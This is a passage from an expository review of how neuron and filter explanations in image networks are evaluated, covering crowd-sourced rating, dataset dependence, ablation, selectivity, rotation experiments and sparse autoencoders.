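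The area under the ROC curve is the probability that an activating image shows more of the concept than a non-activating one. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this close to the forced-choice task, in which people choose between two photographs. For a rare concept, a name can be much too broad and still score well, because most non-activating images lack even the broader concept.

Mixing top images with random ones has the same weakness. The caption-based score of Chiaburu and colleagues, for instance, includes only five random images per neuron. If 1% of all images show the concept but don't activate the neuron, a random sample of five has only about a 5% chance of including one.

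### Rating images from the whole dataset

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked crowd workers about images from a unit's whole range of activation. They measured the correlation between the two vectors,

$$
\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},
$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. Computing $a$ is cheap, but $c$ requires people to look at images. With three raters for each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, checking one name for one unit would cost about $600.

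A small random sample does not solve this. A typical ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation images, so 90 images chosen at random would contain no example of it about 91% of the time. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. They first had SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, make a rough estimate of where the concept appears. They then chose images with probability

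$$
q_i\propto\big|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\,\text{SigLIP}}+\epsilon\big|,
$$

where the bars mark values rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives every image some chance of selection. Each selected image receives the weight $1/(n q_i)$. An image that is 20 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample therefore counts one twentieth as much. In the researchers' tests, this gave similar accuracy with about 30 times fewer images.

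Workers saw 15 images at a time and marked those that contained a named concept, such as "ground beetle". To estimate how often they were wrong, the researchers had nine workers rate each of 300 images for five units with clear concepts. About 13% of the answers disagreed with ImageNet's labels.

The researchers combined the answers with Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability in the light of new evidence. If the prior probability of the concept is $\pi$, the error rate is $\eta$, and $r$ of $m$ raters mark the image, then

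$$
P(\text{concept})=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}}{\pi(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}+(1-\pi)\eta^r(1-\eta)^{m-r}}.
$$

With $\eta=0.13$, two marks raise the probability from a prior of 50% to 98%, but from a prior of 1% to only 31%. If the two raters disagree, their answers cancel out and the probability stays at the prior. The researchers mainly took the prior from SigLIP, which reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

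The main study covered 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, with names from five automatic methods. Two raters looked at 90 images for each of the 1,000 pairs of unit and name. This cost $0.72 per pair, or $720 in total, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two improvements.

Even the names from the highest-scoring method, Linear Explanations, fitted poorly, with an average correlation of 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.24 for the transformer. The correlations were 0.18 and 0.15 with one fixed prior for all images instead of SigLIP's estimates. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its names, which may have given it an advantage. With the fixed prior, its lead over the runner-up was only 0.02 to 0.03, not much more than the standard errors.

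Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that two methods based on language models did worse partly because they focus on strongly activating images, which can make descriptions too specific. This is plausible, but CLIP-Dissect also chose names using only each unit's top 100 images, and it had the second-highest average.

### Rater error and rare concepts

A correlation of 0.2 means that the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Part of that weakness may come from the raters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, and a single rater with a 13% error rate looks at all of them. On average, the rater marks

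$$
10\times0.87\approx 9\ \text{true images}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 990\times0.13\approx 129\ \text{false ones}.
$$

If a filter fired for exactly the ten true images, its correlation with these marks would be only 0.21. Using two raters and Bayesian pooling with a 1% prior would raise this to 0.48. A low measured correlation can therefore result from rating errors as well as from a name that fits badly.

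The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes equally often on all images. But few people would mistake a bus for a lizard, so most false marks probably fall on similar-looking things, and the total may be well below 129. SigLIP's prior also helps, because an image that clearly lacks the concept can start at a probability of 0.1%, and two false marks then raise it to only about 4%. However, the prior can also largely outweigh the raters' marks, which could introduce bias for parts that SigLIP recognises badly.

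### A recount of part filters

The crowd method could be used to check the AlexNet annotators' answers, but it would need some changes. Nearly every photograph of a car shows a wheel, so asking whether a photograph contains one would hardly distinguish a wheel filter from a car filter. Raters would have to judge small regions instead. A recount could go as follows:

1. Annotators name what each filter responds to from its top images, as before.
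2. A program selects regions from other photographs, favouring those where the filter responds strongly or where SigLIP expects the named part.
3. Two raters mark the regions that show the part, without seeing the filter's response.
4. The researchers pool the marks and calculate the correlation, along with precision and recall.

Checking the roughly 290 "semantic part" answers at $0.72 per name would cost about $210 and would show how many of these filters respond to the named part over their whole range. Annotators had matched filters to 59 labelled parts, but only 34 passed the stricter detection test, so many names would probably fit the full range less well than they fit the top ten images.

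The first step is necessary because the crowd workers only confirm or reject names they are given. If nobody proposes "door handle", the method cannot discover it. Testing all 256 filters against the 105 labelled parts would cost about $19,000 and would still miss every unlabelled part. Programs can also suggest names. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) mostly drew candidates from the 20,000 most common English words, but a list of single words does not include "door handle".

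### Names that change with the image pool

Top images can also suggest the wrong candidate. In one experiment, Oikarinen and Weng looked at units in ResNet-50's output layer, where the correct name of each unit is known. The image pool, CIFAR-100, contained no birds. For the little blue heron and great white heron units, the top images showed dolphins and dinosaurs. A person asked to name the shared concept would have had no reason to think of herons. CLIP-Dissect still found both names by comparing images and words with CLIP, and it named 22 of 59 bird units correctly.

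Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network twice, using Network Dissection with two different sets of images. For 60 of them, the two labels were very different:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k images | Label from PASCAL images |
|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | horse |
| 257 | tent | bus |
| 384 | washer | bicycle |
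| 446 | pool table | television |

The two datasets differ in their labels as well as their images, so the disagreement has more than one possible cause. Some of these neurons may respond to a simple shape that neither dataset labels. A washing machine's round door looks a little like a bicycle wheel, and pool tables and televisions are both rectangular. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the neurons might respond to both concepts, but the concept from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other.

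Human annotators had the same problem with text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model, using sentences from four collections. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question website asked about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia described dated historical events. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. An annotator who saw only one collection would have been confident in a name that didn't fit the top sentences from another.

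As a control, which the AlexNet study lacked, the annotators also judged sets of ten random sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11. On average, each annotator therefore reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets. The rate for AlexNet panels should be lower, because a pattern here needed only three of the ten sentences rather than seven.

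Resampling the images is a simple way to check whether a unit's name is stable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 new samples from the same pool, with repeats allowed, and ran a naming program on each. They listed the most frequent names until these accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a unit gets "wheel" 60 times and "tyre" 36 times, the list contains both. Yan et al. also proved a lower bound on the probability that the list includes the right name, provided the candidates include it and it fits better than the others by a clear margin.

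However, resampling cannot add anything that the pool lacks, so no resample of CIFAR-100 contains a heron. Yan and colleagues also show that rare concepts need large pools. By their bound, estimating recall to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 184 images that show the concept. If one image in 1,000 shows it, the pool must contain about 184,000 images.

### Units with several concepts

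A polysemantic unit can have a different name in each pool simply because all the names are correct. Chiaburu and colleagues link such units to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature in a combination of neurons. One neuron then contributes to several features. The AlexNet filter for wheels, legs and paws may be an example.

Suppose such a filter fires for 300 wheels, 200 legs and 100 paws, with the strongest responses to wheels. Judging by the top images alone, "wheel" seems to have a precision of 100%, but its precision over all 600 responses is 50%, although its recall could still be perfect.

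Linear Explanations can describe such units as a weighted sum, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat". In an automatic comparison on ResNet-50, one version had an average correlation of 0.18 when limited to one label per unit, and 0.29 when it used 4.4 labels on average. Some of the extra labels may have been closely related, such as several breeds of dog, so the gain does not prove that the units are polysemantic. Describing each activation range separately, as La Rosa and colleagues do, took up to 15 concepts per unit and had an average correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.14 for describing the highest range alone. Those descriptions used Broden's labels, which lack many of the animal species that ResNet-50 learns to recognise.

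## Experiments that remove filters or rotate the representation

A name can fit a filter's full range of responses even if the network barely uses that filter to recognise anything. Raters cannot detect this, because they see which images make a filter respond but not what later layers do with the response. Rating filters one at a time also assumes that a single filter is the right thing to name. Researchers have tested how much the network relies on filters by switching them off, and have tested the assumption about single filters by mixing filters together and checking whether the mixtures are harder to name.

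### About nine filters per class

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off each of AlexNet's 256 fifth-layer filters in turn by setting its activation map to zero. For an object class with a set of images $I$, they defined the discriminativeness of filter $j$ as the average fall in the network's score for that class,

$$
\delta_j=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\big(s_i-s_i^{\,j}\big),
$$

where $s_i$ is the score for image $i$ with the complete network and $s_i^{\,j}$ is the score without filter $j$. If three car photographs score 80, 70 and 60 with the filter and 74, 66 and 58 without it, its discriminativeness for cars is (6 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 4.

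They called a filter discriminative if this value was more than twice the standard deviation of all 256 values for the class. An average of nine filters per class passed, but only seven did for cars. This number depends on the cut-off, and about six filters would pass even if the values were normally distributed noise around zero.

Removing the filters together gives better evidence that they matter. With all filters in place, the average score was 69.2. Removing a class's discriminative filters lowered it by 48.6 points, and removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. That is about 5.4 points per discriminative filter and 0.12 for each of the others. The researchers apparently chose the filters and measured the losses on the same images, which would exaggerate the difference somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a ratio of more than 40. The two losses add up to more than 69.2, so the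 effect of removing one group must depend partly on whether the other is present.

The annotators had already judged all these filters, so the researchers could check what the discriminative ones respond to. The "not sure" shares below are calculated from the others.

| Annotators' answer | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else | 10% | 30% |
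| No | 78% | 18% |
| Not sure | about 2% | about 8% |

In a typical class, just under four of the nine discriminative filters respond to a part. The class has about 18 part filters, so roughly one in five of them is discriminative, compared with about one in 40 of the other filters. Most part filters still make little difference on their own.

Duplication may be one reason. The annotators found about three filters for each part they named, so if one wheel filter is removed, others can still respond to wheels. Removing all the filters named "wheel" at once would test this, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did not group filters by name.

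They suggest that the overlap between discriminative filters and part filters led earlier researchers to think that part filters were common. This explanation fits the pictures that Simonyan and colleagues made from class scores well, because the filters that contribute most to a score should also shape such a picture most, and 40% of them respond to parts. It fits Zeiler and Fergus less well, because they displayed a random subset of filters. Their impression probably came more from how few patches they examined.

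### Blacking out the parts themselves

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the intact network on photographs with parts removed. They used the PASCAL-Part masks to black out one part at a time, and averaged the fall in the class score over all photographs that contained the part. For cars, the doors and wheels mattered most. For buses, the windows mattered most and the wheels mattered little, perhaps because other things often hide the wheels in the dataset's photographs. Blacking out the torso had a large effect for horses and cows but a smaller one for cats and dogs, which people often photograph in close-up.

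Across the 105 labelled parts, this fall in score had a correlation of 0.65 with the average precision of the part's best filter combination. The researchers conclude that the network learns discriminative parts much better than other parts, and say they have established this common assumption as fact.

Their other correlations make this doubtful. The fall in score had an even higher correlation with the part's size relative to the object (0.87), which is unsurprising because blacking out a large part removes more of the object. Size also had the correlation of 0.7 with average precision mentioned earlier. One can estimate how much of the 0.65 remains after allowing for size with a partial correlation:

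$$
\frac{0.65-0.87\times0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.87^2)(1-0.7^2)}}\approx 0.12.
$$

With 105 parts, a correlation of 0.12 is not clearly different from zero, so size could account for nearly all of the relationship. But some parts support the researchers' view. The wheels of bicycles and motorbikes cover only about 20% of the object but have an average precision of around 60, and the wheel is the only part that matters much for recognising a bicycle.

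Blacking out a random area of the same size in each photograph would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include this test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also point out that the outline of a blacked-out part is still visible. A black disc under a car may well be enough to suggest a wheel.

### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether researchers should pay so much attention to units with clear preferences. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class by

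$$
\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},
$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. The VGG-16 unit that averaged 158 for buses and 15 for everything else would have a selectivity of 0.83.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective units tended to matter less (a correlation of −0.43), mainly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units may even harm performance.

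However, class selectivity is a poor measure of whether a filter responds to a part. Suppose a filter responds only to wheels, and four of ten classes have wheels. If its average activation is 10 for each of these four classes and zero for the rest, its class selectivity is only (10 − 3.3) / (10 + 3.3) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features and do not know whether their results apply to that kind of selectivity.

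In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the removals but measured the effect on each class separately. One fifth-layer unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit halved accuracy on the waterfall class. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit did the most damage to classes in which wheels are important. These results are compatible with the small overall effects that Morcos and colleagues found, because a large loss in a few classes hardly changes an average over hundreds.

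For more than half of the units in the scene network's fifth layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by at least ten points. However, picking the worst-affected of 365 classes will always make a unit look somewhat important, even if removing it only changes a few answers at random. A better test is to predict which class will be worst affected. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this from a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, using units from three copies of the network. On two further copies, it picked the correct class out of 365 39% of the time. Knowing which concepts a unit matches therefore gives some information about what the unit contributes to recognition. Class selectivity predicted the worst-affected class almost as accurately (38%), so the test does not show that concepts are a better guide than classes.

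Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16, also trained on 365 kinds of scene. For ski resorts, the four most important of the last convolutional layer's 512 units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just these four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% at telling ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50%. Larger removals had these effects:

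| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different images, so the result does not come from choosing and testing units on the same data, which may partly explain the AlexNet result. They also found that units important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than units important to one class or none. This would make sense if, for example, a unit that detects snow helps the network recognise several kinds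 of winter scene.

Removing single units can also underestimate a concept's importance, because several units may respond to the same thing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this duplication in the networks it tested. It also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some for none. A network that lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers could still recover to within four percentage points of its earlier performance.

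Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise a further objection. Removal shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the rest of the network has come to depend on. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn such units in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$
\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\times\text{average selectivity}.
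$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In one network, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over two percentage points. In another, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing around two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had moved into combinations of units, and found that it had mostly disappeared from those too.

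This is strong evidence that networks can classify images well without class-selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand networks. But an ordinary network may depend on the selective units it has learned, as the losses for youth hostels and ski resorts show. Leavitt and Morcos penalised preferences for classes, not parts, so a filter that responds to wheels on many kinds of vehicle would have incurred only a moderate penalty. Testing whether a network can do without part filters would require a similar experiment that penalises responses to parts.

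### Random mixtures of filters

The removal experiments treat the filter as a natural unit of the network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted this. If a layer's activations for an image $x$ form a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, then finding a unit's top images means finding the images with the highest value in one position of the list. The researchers instead gave every position a random weight, added up the weighted values, and looked for the images with the highest total:

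$$
x'=\arg\max_{x}\ \langle\phi(x),v\rangle,\qquad v\text{ random}.
$$

A direction is a set of weights for combining the units in a layer. In AlexNet, and in a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and not in the individual units. If so, asking what fraction of filters respond to parts would make little sense, because any random mixture would do about as well as a filter. But their evidence is rows of example images that they inspected themselves, without raters or counts.

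*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* tested the same idea by rotating a whole layer. A rotation replaces all units with an equal number of mixtures and loses no information. With two units whose activations are $a$ and $b$, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$
r_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad r_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.
$$

Suppose the first unit has an activation of 10 on wheels and the second 10 on grass. The mixture $r_1$ is then 7.1 for both, so it does not distinguish them, while $r_2$ is 7.1 for wheels and −7.1 for grass. Neither original unit remains, but the first can be recovered as $(r_1+r_2)/\sqrt2$. A later layer could compute this sum if its weights were adjusted.

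The researchers applied a random rotation to all 256 fifth-layer units of a scene-trained AlexNet. They then counted how many distinct concepts were matched by at least one unit, using their usual test of overlap with labelled regions. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. With partial rotations, the count fell gradually as the rotation increased. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both.

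Rotation hardly affected performance: after the researchers retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it. A network can therefore recognise scenes almost as well when its individual units don't match concepts, so something other than the needs of recognition must explain why the original units do. Klindt and colleagues mention the common explanation that functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which makes the units' own directions different from all others during training.

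The two results differ mainly because the researchers judged the units differently. A weighted sum gives similar scores to images with similar activations, so the few highest-scoring images will often resemble one another even if the weights are random. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at those images and accepted any visible similarity. The later test used regions from the whole dataset and required them to overlap with a particular label.

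The top images of the best head detector in the rotated layer looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset it overlapped less with labelled heads than the best head detector in the original layer did. An annotator who saw only the top images, as the AlexNet experts did, might well have accepted both units.

The 80% fall is in the number of distinct concepts that units match, not in the share of units that match a concept. That share would fall by less if rotation left many mixtures matching the same few concepts.

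Removal experiments give further evidence that the units' own directions are special. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotated a layer, set one mixture of units to zero, and rotated the layer back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, this usually reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a real unit did. Picking the worst of 365 classes doesn't explain the difference, since the researchers picked it the same way for units and mixtures. Overall accuracy differed very little between removing a unit and removing a mixture.

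Nobody seems to have published a blind test in which people rate random directions of an image network alongside its real filters, or an untrained network alongside a trained one. The human ratings in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* cover only two trained networks without rotation. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel examined an untrained network, but with their automatic score. For one object class, a single annotator could rate 256 filter panels and 256 random-direction panels in a little over four hours, at half a minute each. If the annotator named a part in 7% of the filter panels and 6% of the random-direction panels, we would learn almost nothing about filters from the count of part filters. If the second figure were close to zero, the objection of Szegedy and colleagues would largely disappear, at least for parts.

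### Counting combinations instead of filters

Even if single filters are special, a network may represent most parts by several filters together. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, studied this by learning a weight for each filter and each labelled concept. At each position in an image, they checked which filters exceeded their own top 0.5% of activations, and added up the weights of those filters. The position counted as part of the concept if the sum was positive:

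$$
\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}\big[A_k(x)>T_k\big]>0.
$$

Here $A_k$ is the activation of filter $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In AlexNet's fifth layer, these combinations outlined 76% of 682 concepts at least as well as the best single filter. Most of the exceptions had few training images or covered less than 1% of an image. A door handle could easily be in both groups, so the method may be least reliable for the small parts that datasets tend to leave out.

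For parts, performance peaked at about eight filters, then fell. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to unstable training with more filters, so eight is not necessarily the number the network uses. The genetic algorithm, which used a different measure of success, chose about 19 filters per part. Both results suggest that a part typically involves several filters. Different concepts also share filters. For example, one fifth-layer filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

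Counting combinations of filters makes it hard to say what fraction of filters respond to parts. If each of Broden's 234 parts used eight of the 256 filters, chosen at random, the chance that a given filter was in none of the combinations would be $(1-8/256)^{234}$, or less than 0.1%. Almost every filter would help to detect some part, even if hardly any filter responded to one reliably. Real combinations are not random, and Fong and Vedaldi found that many filters were never the best one for any concept. But the fraction still depends on how large a filter's weight must be for it to count as part of a combination.

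Part coverage is easier to adapt, because one can still ask for how many parts some combination works. That figure says little about individual filters, however. If one simply adds up weighted activations, without Fong and Vedaldi's thresholds, a rotation $Q$ makes no difference at all:

$$
w\cdot f(x)=(Qw)\cdot(Qf(x)).
$$

Every weighted sum of the original filters is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones. A layer with many part filters and a layer with none could therefore have identical part coverage by this measure.

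Another option is to find directions that are easier to name than the filters. Klindt and colleagues grouped images with similar activations in an early layer of ResNet-50 and used the centre of each group as a direction. Their automatic index, which measures how similar a direction's top five images are, was higher for these directions than for single units. This is partly to be expected, since a method that groups similar images should find directions whose top images are similar. The human judgements used to validate the index covered only single units, so people have not confirmed the improvement. The layer is also early in the network, where there are few part detectors.

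The researcher chooses the number of such directions. Klindt and colleagues tried 128, 256 and 512 directions for a layer of 256 units, and the index stayed about the same. A count of nameable directions could therefore be four times as high in one analysis as in another of the same network.

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of a large set, have the same problem on a larger scale. For the vision transformers whose features people located and described, Colin and colleagues allowed 38 active features at each image patch, out of a set ten times as large as the layer. The set had 3,840 features for the smallest model and 7,680 for each of the others. A filter that responds to wheels, legs and paws might become three separate features, each with one clear name. That would help an annotator, but it would change both the number of part detectors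 and the total number of features.

A network's design fixes its number of filters, but the analyst chooses the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. If 400 of 7,680 features responded to parts, the share would be about 5%. A set twice as large might split a "wheel" feature into car wheels and bicycle wheels, or it might mostly add finer kinds of texture, so the share could rise or fall. Some features may also never become active, and the analyst has to decide whether to include them in the total.

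The features that people rate are rarely a random sample either. Colin and colleagues chose 559 images from different categories and took the three features that contributed most to the model's decision on each, leaving out features that were active on more than 10% of patches. This gave between 500 and 1,300 different features per model. The selection is sensible for comparing models by the features they rely on, but a poor basis for estimating what share of all features respond to parts. In AlexNet, the filters that mattered most for a class were almost six times as likely to respond to a part as filters in general, so the features Colin and colleagues selected may also respond to parts more often than most.
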